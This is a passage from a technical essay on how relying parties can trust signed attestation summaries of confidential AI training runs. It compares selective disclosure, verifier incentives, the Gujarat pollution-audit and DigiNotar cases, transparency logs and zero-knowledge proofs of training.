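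Detailed results are useful because relying parties have different needs. One hospital may worry that the host could read patient data in memory, while another cares mostly about outdated firmware. A common set of scores lets each apply its own rules. It also makes a lax verifier easier to spot. Eastmoor's PASSED looks the same as Northgate's, but a vector with a warning for `hardware` would show that Eastmoor had accepted chips with known flaws. Fossati and colleagues also want an auditor to be able to reconstruct the context in which the verifier assigned the scores.

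One reason to give a coarse answer is that a recipient can always ask for more detail, but nobody can take back a detail once it is disclosed. Details about known flaws help attackers, and unusual combinations of scores can identify a device. Vendor details let a service reject devices because of who made them, even if they work properly. Many recipients would only store the extra information.

The two positions overlap. Fossati and colleagues let the requester ask for a result without the vector, and Ounsworth and colleagues allow detail where the relying party needs it and is authorised to see it. They differ on whether to include that detail by default, and on whether scores are sensitive at all. The privacy section of the EAR draft (IETF, 2026) lists raw and annotated evidence as things it should be possible to leave out, but not the vector. Ounsworth and colleagues treat detailed appraisal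 outcomes as potentially sensitive too. Neither draft is settled, and Ounsworth and colleagues call theirs rough.

The case for publishing detail seems stronger for D's VSA than for an EAR, because an EAR describes a running server, which an attacker might exploit today, while the VSA describes a finished run. Northgate could publish only the worst score in each category across all machines and rounds. That would be at most eight numbers and wouldn't reveal the cluster's size. If D still uses the same machines with the same flaws, publication could wait until they are patched. A precisely defined level would make most of these numbers unnecessary, because the definition already sets the minimum scores.

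### Selective disclosure as a middle course

D could also let Northgate sign the details and then decide which of them to show to each recipient. Fett and colleagues' standard does this for JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), a common format for signed claims that EAR can also use. It works as follows:

1. For each claim that D may want to hide, Northgate combines a new salt with the claim's name and value, and hashes the result.
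2. Northgate puts the digests into the token in place of the claims and signs it.
3. Northgate gives D the token along with all the salts, names and values.
4. D passes the token to the hospital with the salts, names and values of the claims it wants to reveal.
5. The hospital checks the signature, hashes what it received and looks for those digests in the token.

D can withhold a claim but can't change one, because the digest would no longer match. The hospital sees the digests of the withheld claims, but the salts prevent it from guessing their contents.

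Prorock, Steele and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Disclosure CBOR Web Tokens (SD-CWT)*, a draft, adapt the method to CBOR, a more compact binary format. Their example is an inspection certificate. Everyone can see whether the most recent inspection was a pass, when it took place and in which country, while the holder can hide the inspector's licence number, the earlier dates and the exact location. D's certificate might look like this:

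| Claim | Hospital | Regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Weights' digest, policy, result, exceptions | Always visible | Always visible |
| GPU model | Revealed | Revealed |
| Number of GPUs | Withheld | Revealed |
| Band of training computation | Withheld | Revealed |
| Dataset suppliers | Withheld | Revealed |

D must not be able to hide the exceptions. Fett and colleagues forbid issuers from making anything hideable that is critical to a token's validity, such as its expiry date. The same rule should cover a note that evidence is missing, because D would have good reason to withhold it. A reseller could withhold it too, since the standard lets anyone who holds a token remove disclosures before forwarding it, unless the recipient requires a proof signed with the original holder's private key. Prorock and colleagues make that proof mandatory. It would give D some of the audience restriction that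 Ounsworth and colleagues want, but a hospital could no longer simply pass the certificate to a contractor along with the weights.

SLSA doesn't define selective disclosure for VSAs. Northgate could issue a token alongside the VSA and include the weights' digest in both. It could instead put the salted digests in a VSA extension field, which ordinary software would ignore, and let D reveal the values separately.

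Selective disclosure doesn't make tokens anonymous. Two recipients who compare their tokens can tell that they are the same, even if D has revealed nothing to either, because the signature and digests are identical. Fett and colleagues suggest issuing a batch of tokens with different salts and keys and with rounded or randomised times, and using a different token for each recipient. That wouldn't work for D, since every token would still contain the digest of the same weights. It also wouldn't stop Northgate from recognising a token that a recipient showed them. Prorock and colleagues call their format unsuitable where the issuer must not learn how people use it. This matters less to a company that openly sells a model than it would to a patient or a voter.

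The number of digests can also reveal information. If Northgate adds a claim about patient records only for models trained on them, an extra digest would suggest that a model was trained on patient records. Fett and colleagues recommend adding decoy digests in such cases, which look like the digests of hidden claims but correspond to no claim.

D may find it harder to resist pressure to reveal details, because once a hospital knows that Northgate has signed the number of GPUs, it can make disclosing that number a condition of the sale. Ounsworth and colleagues say that issuers and holders should reject excessive requests, but a small developer may not be able to refuse its largest customer. D can only reveal or withhold a signed value, so it can't use its signed total of 7.2 × 10^24 operations to show that it stayed below a limit without revealing the total. To keep the total hidden, either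 Northgate has to sign the band as a separate claim in advance, or D needs a zero-knowledge proof, which Ounsworth and colleagues recommend for highly sensitive claims.

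## What trust moves onto the verifier

Whichever details D reveals, the hospital never examines the quotes and reports themselves. It has to infer from a signed PASSED that the training met Northgate's policy. The inference needs six premises:

1. The signature is Northgate's.
2. Northgate received authentic evidence.
3. The evidence was complete.
4. Northgate applied the named policy correctly.
5. Northgate had no reason to misreport the result.
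6. The hardware reports were sound, meaning that each chip really was in the state it reported.

If one of these premises is false, the VSA may be wrong even though it passes all seven of the hospital's checks. A regulator that obtained D's whole archive, including the training image's source code, would need fewer of them and would trust different parties.

| Premise | Whom the regulator trusts, with the raw evidence | Whom the hospital trusts, with only the VSA |
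|---|---|---|
| 1. Signature | Nobody, since it doesn't need Northgate's signature | Northgate, to keep its private key safe |
| 2. Authentic evidence | The chip makers' certificates, and Northgate for the dates | Northgate, to have checked the certificates and nonces |
| 3. Complete evidence | D, for anything whose absence leaves no visible gap | D, and Northgate to have looked for gaps |
| 4. Correct appraisal | Its own staff and software | Northgate's competence |
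| 5. No reason to misreport | Nobody, since it reaches its own verdict | Northgate's honesty |
| 6. Sound hardware | Intel and NVIDIA | Intel and NVIDIA |

The regulator still depends on Northgate for the dates. If the regulator opens the archive in 2027, it has to trust Northgate's record of which nonce Northgate sent on which day, unless the regulator sent its own nonces during the run.

Both have difficulty establishing that the evidence is complete. The regulator can count the reports and look for breaks in the chain of checkpoint records, but it can't count machines that D never mentioned, unless the training software would have refused to work with them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, recommends several ways to detect withheld information. Auditors could track a company's computing power to find undisclosed training runs, sample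 its logs at random, and offer employees a protected channel for reporting problems. If the company refuses access without a good reason, the auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion. According to the proposal, tracking computing power is technically hard, and auditors doing less thorough audits will probably have to rely on what the company tells them. The hospital can't tell from the VSA whether Northgate took any of these steps.

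The fifth premise is slightly stronger than the inference needs, since a verifier with a reason to lie may still be honest. But the hospital can't observe honesty, and it can find out who pays Northgate. In the hospital's case, the second, third and fourth premises also depend on Northgate's honesty, because a dishonest verifier could accept forged reports, ignore missing ones or misapply the policy. The hospital therefore shouldn't treat the six premises as independent risks.

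### One trust relationship instead of many

Without any evidence, the hospital would have to take D's word for everything. Raw evidence replaces most of that trust with trust in the chip makers and in whoever reviewed the training software. With a VSA, the hospital still has to trust the chip makers, and it has to trust Northgate as well. So using a VSA instead of raw evidence doesn't remove anyone whose failure could mislead the hospital. If NVIDIA's signing keys leaked, the hospital would be deceived just as the regulator would.

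The VSA saves the hospital a lot of work. To appraise the evidence itself, the hospital would need the same certificates, reference values and revocation data as Northgate, and staff who could review D's code. With a VSA, it needs Northgate's public key and a policy it accepts. Birkholz and colleagues describe this as an advantage of attestation results, which require "a trust relationship with one entity rather than a larger set of entities". The hospital still depends on the chip makers, but Northgate now decides which of them to trust and how far. A hospital that distrusted one chip maker could act on that only if the policy or the level named the hardware.

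SLSA recommends concentrating trust for a similar reason. It advises organisations to examine a few platforms carefully by hand and then check the many artifacts from those platforms automatically, so that the manual work doesn't grow with the number of artifacts. A hospital that buys ten models could investigate Northgate once instead of studying ten training runs.

SLSA's maintainers warn that a VSA "does not protect against compromise of the verifier", and give a malicious insider as an example. One signature from Northgate's key is enough to deceive the hospital, whereas deceiving the regulator about D's run would require forging signatures from Intel and NVIDIA hardware or getting malicious code past the review. The same key also works for every other model and customer that relies on Northgate.

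Accepting more verifiers increases the risk of trusting a compromised one if a pass from any of them is sufficient. If each verifier has an independent 1% chance of being compromised in a given year, a hospital that accepts 20 verifiers has an 18% chance each year that at least one of them is compromised.

D also takes on a new risk, because it has to trust Northgate to keep its evidence confidential. Birkholz and colleagues note that a verifier may share sensitive evidence with other authorised parties under its own rules, so D needs to know those rules before it sends anything. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that secrets could spread between AI companies that use the same auditor, and recommends confidentiality duties backed by contractual and professional penalties. But a strict duty can harm the hospital, because Northgate may be unable to voice doubts that it can't explain without revealing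 D's secrets.

### Who could be the verifier

Nobody who could plausibly do the job is free of drawbacks.

| Verifier | Main advantage | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| D itself | Knows the run best, and no secrets leave the company | Profits from a pass |
| The cloud company that hosts the run | Has its own records of the machines D rented | D is its customer |
| A chip maker | The hospital depends on it anyway | Sells chips to D and would have to report its own flaws |
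| A paid auditor | Needn't have a stake in the model or the chips | Wants D to hire it again |
| A public body | Doesn't need D's business and may be able to demand evidence | May lack skilled staff or face political pressure |

If **D** signs its own VSA, the hospital is almost back to taking D's word. D could assign the appraisal to a separate internal audit department, but *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that such departments are too dependent on the company to provide credible assurance by themselves. A developer and an outsider can also honestly disagree on the kind of question that a VSA reduces to PASSED or FAILED. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's assessment of its own models with access to a private version of the report and other internal data.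 METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A **cloud company** has less to gain from a false pass than D does, unless D is one of its largest customers or it owns a share of D. But it has physical access to the machines, so if it hosted the training and was also the verifier, it would be judging evidence it is unusually well placed to falsify. The draft of SLSA's Build Environment track describes cloud companies as complex organisations that often give outsiders limited means of checking them over time.

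A **chip maker** is a natural choice for the hardware appraisal because the hospital already depends on it and it knows its own hardware better than anyone. It is less suited to the training appraisal, which requires access to D's code and dataset records, because making chips doesn't qualify a company to review either. The chip maker would also have a reason to be lenient about known flaws in its own products, especially if a warning would make a large customer lose a sale.

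An **auditor** such as Northgate can avoid these conflicts, but D pays its fees. *Frontier AI Auditing* says payment should never depend on the result, but that this isn't enough, because an auditor may still expect future work or continued access to depend on a favourable result. It also recommends that lead auditors hold no direct shares in the companies they audit, and that no single client provide a large part of a firm's income. Other industries often set that limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees. If Northgate audited only AI developers, all paying the same fee, it would need at least ten clients to meet the 10% limit and seven to meet the 15% limit. There may not be that many developers training frontier models on confidential GPUs, so the proposal suggests the limit may have to be higher for AI.

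An outside verifier also needs the right to say what it had to leave out. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions, and say whether its findings depended on them. It also included a table of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers of that assessment are in much the same position as the hospital, except that they know roughly what is missing. Northgate's contract with D should include a similar right to disclose omissions, and Northgate should refuse to sign a PASSED summary if D won't allow an important caveat.

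A public body has the least financial reason to please D. It could still be a poor verifier if it can't pay enough to attract people who understand the evidence, or if the government wants D to succeed. D may also worry about which other agencies will see its secrets.

### Choosing a lenient verifier

D could pay two verifiers, Northgate and Eastmoor, and show the hospital only the summary from Eastmoor, which interprets the same six rules less strictly.

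The VSA format allows FAILED results, but SLSA doesn't require D to show them to anyone. D could also ask for an informal opinion before requesting a formal appraisal, and then no verifier would sign a FAILED summary. Birkholz and colleagues assume that a relying party treats a machine as non-compliant until it receives a satisfactory result. Following this rule protects a hospital from a developer that shows it nothing, but the hospital still can't tell whether a developer passed at the first attempt or after four failures.

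Trying several verifiers helps D even if they are all equally strict. Suppose each one has an independent 10% chance of wrongly passing a run that broke the policy. If D takes such a run to five of them, it has a 41% chance of getting at least one pass. The hospital sees one PASSED summary from a firm with a 10% error rate and can't know about the other four appraisals.

The hospital can limit this by naming one verifier before D applies, or by requiring D to disclose every verifier it approached. The second rule depends on D's honesty, although a contract could penalize a false answer. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends standard contract terms for the same purpose. AI developers and outside evaluators currently tend to negotiate individual, confidential contracts, and sometimes the public doesn't learn who the evaluator was.

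### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides good evidence on what happens when companies choose their own auditors. It describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state's High Court had introduced private audits in 1996 because government inspections seemed to have failed to enforce the pollution limits, so a public body is not automatically the better choice.

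Factories hired and paid their own auditors under this system. It had safeguards on paper, such as letting a firm audit the same factory for at most three years in a row and allowing the regulator to decertify firms for false reports. But factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the experiment, cost about 40,000 rupees. Auditors apparently often skipped some of the measurements.

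The experiment covered 473 factories. A random draw put 233 of them into a new system and left 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers assigned each factory an auditor, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- **Central payment.** Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a common fund.
- **Back-checks.** Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor.
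- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

The researchers also had colleges repeat readings at some factories in the old system, so they could compare auditors' honesty under both systems. The first two rows below are for particulates, a form of air pollution.

| | Old system | New system |
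|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings just below the limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the particulate limit, but 59% of the back-checks exceeded it. Across all pollutants, the figures imply that a buyer who relied on an auditor's "compliant" reading would have been wrong about a third of the time under the old system and roughly one time in twelve under the new one.

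Some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution in the new one, which suggests that the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors. The factories also responded by polluting less. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the experimenters' own research network, puts the reduction at 28%. In 2015 Gujarat introduced software that assigns auditors at random statewide, so neither the auditors nor the regulator can choose who audits whom.

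Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as one package, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments helped, but the researchers hadn't randomised that change separately. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. If factories could still choose their auditors, for instance, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency despite the back-checks.

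The researchers caution that their results may not apply to other sectors. Northgate has much the same conflict of interest, since D chooses it, pays it and wants a pass, but its opportunities for cheating are different. It can't forge a chip's signature the way a pollution auditor could invent a number, but it can ignore missing or failed reports without the hospital noticing.

To back-check Northgate, a second verifier would reappraise D's archive. In one respect this would work better than in Gujarat, because archived evidence stays the same while a factory's emissions can change in ten days. But the second verifier couldn't collect new evidence about a finished run, so it couldn't fill a gap in the archive.

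Random assignment would be harder to copy. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and far fewer are likely to be able to appraise a confidential training run. D would also lose control over who reads its source code, and might be assigned a firm that works for its closest competitor. Central payment looks easier, since developers could pay a fixed fee into a fund run by a regulator or an industry body, and the fund would pay the verifier.

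Honest reports also mattered in Gujarat because the regulator acted on violations. In the year before the experiment, it cut off the electricity or water of about 10% of the factories in the study. A hospital can only refuse to buy D's model, which may not worry D much if other customers are less careful.

### DigiNotar and the theft of a trusted signature

An honest verifier can still fail. DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority, a company that signs certificates stating that a public key belongs to a particular website. Browsers accept these certificates without seeing the evidence behind them, much as the hospital accepts a VSA.

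*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) describes the security company Fox-IT's investigation of the break-in at DigiNotar. An intruder entered the network on 17 June 2011 and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar discovered false certificates on 19 July, revoked the ones it found, hired a security firm and believed it had contained the problem. The public learned of the break-in only after 28 August, when a Gmail user posted a warning from his browser. For weeks, attackers had been using a false certificate for Google's websites to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 users, almost all of them in Iran.

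The investigators identified 531 false certificates but couldn't rule out others. The intruder had broken into all eight servers that managed certificates and tampered with the logs, which DigiNotar generally kept on the same servers. False certificates could also look identical to genuine ones in every way that mattered for checking them. So nobody could rely on any certificate from those servers, even a genuine one. The Dutch government and most browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar in early September, and a court declared it bankrupt on 20 September.

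PricewaterhouseCoopers had audited DigiNotar and certified that its management system for issuing certificates met European standards. Yet Hoogstraaten and colleagues found that DigiNotar didn't strictly enforce the divisions within its network and that its firewall allowed many exceptions. If Northgate shows the hospital a similar certificate, the hospital has some evidence of good procedures, but it can't conclude from this that the signing key is safe.

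A thief with Northgate's key could sign a PASSED summary for any set of weights. The thief would still have to get those weights to the hospital, and a false VSA would probably reach far fewer people than a false certificate for Google. But detection might take longer. The Gmail user saw a warning because Chrome made an extra check on certificates for Google's own sites. The hospital has no similar independent way to check whether Northgate itself signed a summary. Northgate, like DigiNotar, might also keep quiet about a break-in it thought it had contained.

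Recovery should be easier than for DigiNotar's customers. D's chips signed the evidence with keys that Northgate never held, so if D kept its archive, another verifier could reappraise the evidence and sign a new VSA. In the meantime, the hospital would have to decide whether to keep using a model whose only assurance had become worthless. The Dutch tax administration faced a similar choice. It kept some of its DigiNotar certificates in use, with extra security measures, after most of the others were revoked in November 2011. A hospital that already depended on D's model might well do the same.

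## How a verifier can be checked without showing everyone the evidence

A hospital that has only a VSA can't repeat Northgate's work. But it can limit the damage if Northgate is careless, dishonest or hacked, and make such failures easier to detect.

### Capping what each verifier may certify

The cheapest protection is a list that the hospital keeps itself. SLSA's *Verifying source* tells recipients to map each pair of signing key and verifier identifier to the highest level for which they trust it. In one of its examples, a source-control system claims level 3, but the recipient trusts it only up to level 2. SLSA wrote this for source code, but the hospital could keep a similar list for everything it buys:

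| Signer and verifier | What the hospital accepts |
|---|---|
| Northgate, `training-audits` | NORTHGATE_CONFIDENTIAL_TRAINING, for D's models only |
| Northgate, `release-checks` | Build levels up to 3 |
| Eastmoor | Build levels up to 2 |

Because SLSA's levels are ordered, the hospital can treat a level 3 verdict from Eastmoor as level 2. It can only accept or ignore custom levels, which have no order. The hospital can store its limit on Eastmoor's verdicts with Eastmoor's key, since a trust anchor, as Birkholz and colleagues define it, can include data that restricts what the key's owner may vouch for.

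This list prevents someone who steals Eastmoor's key from certifying a training run. It doesn't protect against theft of Northgate's training key, which would let the thief certify any weights as D's, or against honest mistakes by Northgate in its own field.

SLSA also suggests comparing each new summary with the previous one and raising an alert if anything differs. If D switched from Northgate to Eastmoor between two versions of its model, the hospital's staff would find out and could ask why. The first summary has no earlier one to compare it with, so the hospital has to accept it without this check.

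### Running the verifier's program in a TEE

Birkholz and colleagues describe a stronger protection, in which the verifier has to pass remote attestation itself before the relying party accepts its results. D can demand the same before it sends any evidence. Northgate could do this by running its appraisal program in a TEE:

1. Northgate publishes the program's source code and the digest of the finished image.
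2. The image starts in a TEE and generates one key for signing and one for encryption. The TEE's quote contains digests of both public keys.
3. D checks the quote and encrypts its evidence so that only this program can read it.
4. The program appraises the evidence, signs the VSA and deletes the evidence.
5. The hospital checks that the signing key appears in a quote for the published image.

Northgate's employees then can't read D's evidence or change a verdict, and a thief who breaks into Northgate's offices won't find the signing key there. If both sides want attestation, one of them has to reveal its evidence first. Northgate is the natural one to go first because its program is already public.

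But the hospital now has to appraise a quote, the kind of work the VSA was supposed to spare it. It has to study each version of Northgate's program only once, but it still needs the chip maker's certificates and someone who understands the code. If it delegates this work to another verifier, it needs a way to check that verifier too. The chain of checks ends only when somebody accepts a chip maker's key without further proof and somebody reads the code.

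*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how far outsiders can check the software. If a build is reproducible, the same source code always produces the same bytes, so anyone can rebuild the program and compare digests. The hospital can leave this to others, because one honest person can expose a substituted program by publishing a mismatch. Nobody outside the chip maker can rebuild the lowest layers, such as the processor's microcode, because they are closed source. Trask and colleagues accept this because the attestation already depends on the chip maker. They add that every customer gets the same firmware, so a cloud company can't use it to target one victim.

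A TEE also can't replace human judgement. Northgate's policy requires a review of D's training code, but the program receives only the digest of the image that the reviewers approved. If the review was careless, the verdict may be wrong even though the attestation is valid. Northgate could also withhold some of D's failed reports from the program, unless D sends everything directly to the program and the program itself issues the nonces and counts the machines.

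### Two prototypes for testing finished models

The prototypes closest to this design test finished models rather than appraise evidence about training. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) puts a developer's model and an auditor's test into one TEE, where neither party can read the other's contribution. The TEE runs the test and signs a statement that ties the score to digests of the model, the test code and the test data. When customers later use the model, another TEE confirms that it is the one the auditor tested.

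The team built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a type of TEE without GPUs. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks through the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, compressed to 4 bits per weight.

| | CPU with enclave | Same number of CPU cores, no enclave | GPU, less compressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
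| Accuracy on MMLU, a knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave more than doubled the cost of running the model on a CPU. Schnabl and colleagues say the prototype costs 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but that figure matches the CPU without the enclave. Their prices imply that running the model in the enclave costs about 48 times as much as on a GPU. They expect an overhead of perhaps 5 times with confidential GPUs.

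These overheads would hardly matter to Northgate, because they come from running a language model on a CPU. Northgate's program mostly has to check signatures and compare digests, which an ordinary processor could do for D's 35,712 quotes and reports in minutes.

In 2026, Trask and colleagues ran a more ambitious test using a confidential H100 GPU. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a Google model with secret weights, unpublished prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark. The design was meant to hide the prompts from Google and the weights from AVERI, the nonprofit that evaluated the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute took part in a second test with its own prompts.

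The team reports gaps at the points where the chain of verifiers should end. Google's services signed and verified the attestation, even though Google also owned the model and the cloud. Outsiders can't reproduce the individual builds of the operating system because the build process uses private signing keys. Some of the code that ran the model was proprietary, and nobody could inspect all of it. AVERI knew about these gaps and accepted the setup. The team, about half of whom work at Google, considers legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing costs.

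### Publishing every summary in a log

Even an attested Northgate could appraise D's run twice and show different results to different people. A public append-only log, called a transparency log, makes this harder. The log's operator builds a Merkle tree by combining the entries' digests in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, until only one digest, the root, is left. In a log with a million entries, about 20 digests are enough to prove that a particular VSA is included.

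The hospital would reject any VSA without such a proof. Chrome and Safari already treat most website certificates similarly. A thief who used Northgate's key would have to publish the false summary, and Northgate would find an entry it didn't recognise. Attackers used DigiNotar's false certificates unnoticed for weeks, and a public log could have exposed the certificates sooner. Schnabl and colleagues also publish their test results in a transparency log, so users can look up the score of the model they are using.

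A log would also expose contradictions, such as a PASSED and a FAILED summary for the same weights under the same policy. But D has no reason to publish a failure, so Northgate would have to log it. A stricter rule could require verifiers to log every engagement before training begins. Customers would then see if D had hired five firms and published only one result.

A log can't show that a statement is false. If Northgate wrongly passes D's run and tells everyone the same thing, the log will contain a false PASSED. The operator could also show the hospital and Northgate different versions of the log, which they would notice only if they compared roots. A blockchain, which many computers maintain together, could make such a split less likely, but Allen and colleagues point out that blockchains don't keep data confidential by default.

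A public log would also let a competitor find all of D's threshold results in one place and narrow down the size of D's run. Northgate could instead log a signed, salted digest of each VSA. Northgate would still notice entries it hadn't made, but outsiders could no longer see contradictions.

### Asking more than one verifier

The hospital could also require a PASSED summary from both Northgate and Eastmoor under the same precise policy. Suppose, for illustration, that each firm wrongly passes 5% of bad runs and that their mistakes are independent. Only 0.25% of bad runs would then pass both firms' checks.

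In practice, the two firms share a lot. They may use the same open-source software, the same reference values from NVIDIA and the same archive from D. Suppose something they share fails 2% of the time and misleads both. The chance that both wrongly pass a bad run is now

`0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.022`

or about 2.2%, which is nine times higher. A third verifier would reduce this only to about 2.0%. The hospital would therefore gain more from a second firm that wrote its own software than from several firms using Northgate's. Even then, every verifier relies on the same chips to report their state correctly.

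Requiring more passes also means that honest developers' runs fail more often. If each firm wrongly fails 5% of good runs, a good run has almost a 10% chance of failing at least one of two appraisals. If two of three firms must pass the run, both kinds of error fall to about 0.7%, again assuming independence.

D has to pay for each appraisal and trust each firm with its secrets. Schnabl and colleagues describe the same trade-off for running their protocol on several brands of TEE. Users can choose which brand's attestation to trust, but a single broken TEE can leak the model or the test.

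*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) mentions a method in which several providers repeat the whole computation and a referee settles disputes, so only one provider has to be honest. Few developers would pay to repeat a 90-day training run, but repeating the appraisal is much cheaper. If Northgate and Eastmoor disagreed about one GPU report, a referee might only need to see that report.

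### Sealing the evidence for later

D arranges the 35,712 quotes and reports in a Merkle tree, each with its own salt, and Northgate records the root when it signs the VSA. The root is a digest of the whole archive, so nobody can substitute more favorable evidence later. If a dispute arises, D can show an auditor or a court a single record, with its salt and about 16 digests, without revealing the rest.

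*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a similar separation between committing to evidence and evaluating it. Evaluators would use computers with no outside connection and examine only a random sample to keep costs low. They would have to choose the sample after the commitment, because otherwise the trainer could make sure those records were in order.

The formula for Ge and colleagues' spot checks also works here. If an auditor opens *n* of *N* records and *b* of them are bad, the chance of finding at least one is about 1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)^*b*. For D's archive, this gives:

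| What is wrong | Bad records | Chance with 300 opened | Chance with 3,000 opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU in one round | 1 | 0.8% | 8% |
| One machine in one round | 9 | 7% | 55% |
| One machine in every round | 279 | 90% | Almost 100% |

A less random sample can work better. If the auditor picks one round at random and opens all 1,152 of its records, the auditor is certain to find any machine whose evidence was bad throughout. The auditor should also open all 30 checkpoint records, because a single break in the chain would let D bring in weights trained elsewhere.

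Sampling can't find evidence that D left out of the archive or detect a bad record that looks genuine. D might also claim to have lost the archive when someone asks for it, so its contracts should treat a failure to open a record as a failed appraisal. A sealed archive won't deter anyone if it is never opened, so a regulator could open a few archives at random each year, much as the engineering colleges in Gujarat repeated some of the auditors' readings.

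### Proving compliance with the policy

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. The prover commits to the data and writes the statement as a large set of equations. It then answers random challenges, which it would almost certainly fail if the equations didn't hold. According to Xia and colleagues, checking a proof takes milliseconds to seconds, but producing one takes a lot of computation.

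D could use such a proof to show that its signed hardware evidence meets Northgate's policy. The hospital would then no longer have to trust Northgate to carry out the mechanical part of the appraisal honestly. It would still have to trust the chip makers, and it would need a reliable source for the nonces.

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) studies computations that depend on outside answers, such as human judgements or physical experiments. It shows that, in a standard theoretical model, no zero-knowledge proof system covers all such computations, even if the prover and verifier can run for much longer than the computation itself. If the outside source signs its answers, however, efficient zero-knowledge proofs exist for all of these computations.

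This result applies to the hardware evidence because D's chips sign their reports. It applies to Northgate's opinion of the training code only if Northgate signs that opinion, and the hospital then still has to trust Northgate's review.

### Proving the training itself

A more ambitious proof would cover the training computation and wouldn't depend on confidential hardware. The table shows what some current systems can do, using figures from Xia and colleagues and from *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The systems ran on different hardware and with different settings, so the figures allow only a rough comparison.

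| What the proof covers | System | Model size (parameters) | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of full training | Kaizen | 10.1 million | 882 seconds |
| One step of fine-tuning | VeriLoRA | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds |
| One pass over 2,048 tokens | zkLLM | 13 billion | Just under 15 minutes |
| A score on 512 tokens of test text | zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | 131 seconds for the operations covered |

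At Kaizen's speed, proving 100,000 training steps for a model that is tiny by current standards would take 2.8 years. VeriLoRA handles much larger models because it covers low-rank fine-tuning, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. At 249 seconds per step, proving 10,000 steps would still take 29 days on one GPU. Each proof takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

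The proofs are slow partly because they use exact arithmetic on whole numbers, while GPUs are built for fast, imprecise arithmetic. The proofs must also account for every intermediate value. According to Xia and colleagues, this takes about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory for one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model, although the GPU doesn't need all of it at once. Progress is faster for proofs about a model's answers. The survey lists a commercial system that produces proven answers from a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens per second on one H100.

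*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof that could take over much of a VSA's role. The proof reveals only digests, budgets and whether the training met a data policy, and it would fail if the developer used forbidden data, skipped updates or changed the settings. But *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) says that proofs of training generally don't hide the training procedure, because it is part of the public method for checking the proof. The developer could then keep its data secret but not its training procedure, whereas a VSA hides both.

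Liang and colleagues avoid most of the computation by having the developer prove the model's test results instead of its training. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test texts, which prevents the developer from tuning the model to the test. The developer then proves how well the committed model does on those texts. The computation needed doesn't grow with the length of the training run, but the proof doesn't show which datasets the developer used. The team calculated the times in the table from measurements of individual operations on synthetic data.

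Sampling could make proofs of a full training run practical. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) propose in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that the developer commit to intermediate results at every step. An auditor picks random steps, and the developer repeats them and proves in zero knowledge that the results match the commitments. A device on the cluster's network also records digests of the traffic between machines, since the developer could otherwise invent consistent records for a run that never happened. Unlike most proofs of training, this scheme would hide the model's architecture.

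Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add about 2% to 10% to the developer's costs for a 405-billion-parameter model. Most of the added cost would come from making GPUs give exactly the same result each time. The system doesn't exist yet, and they expect a working proof of concept to take about three years. They also list thirteen open problems.

### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, have built a system that also relies on sampling but replaces most of the cryptographic proof with a trusted recording program. The program runs alongside the training:

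1. Before and after each step, it computes short fingerprints of the weights and of the optimizer state, which is the data that the training algorithm carries from one step to the next. It also hashes the training data for that step.
2. It adds these to a signed chain of records, called the tape.
3. A number derived from the latest records decides whether to check the step, so the developer can't know in advance which steps will be checked.
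4. If the step is selected, the program repeats it and compares the results.

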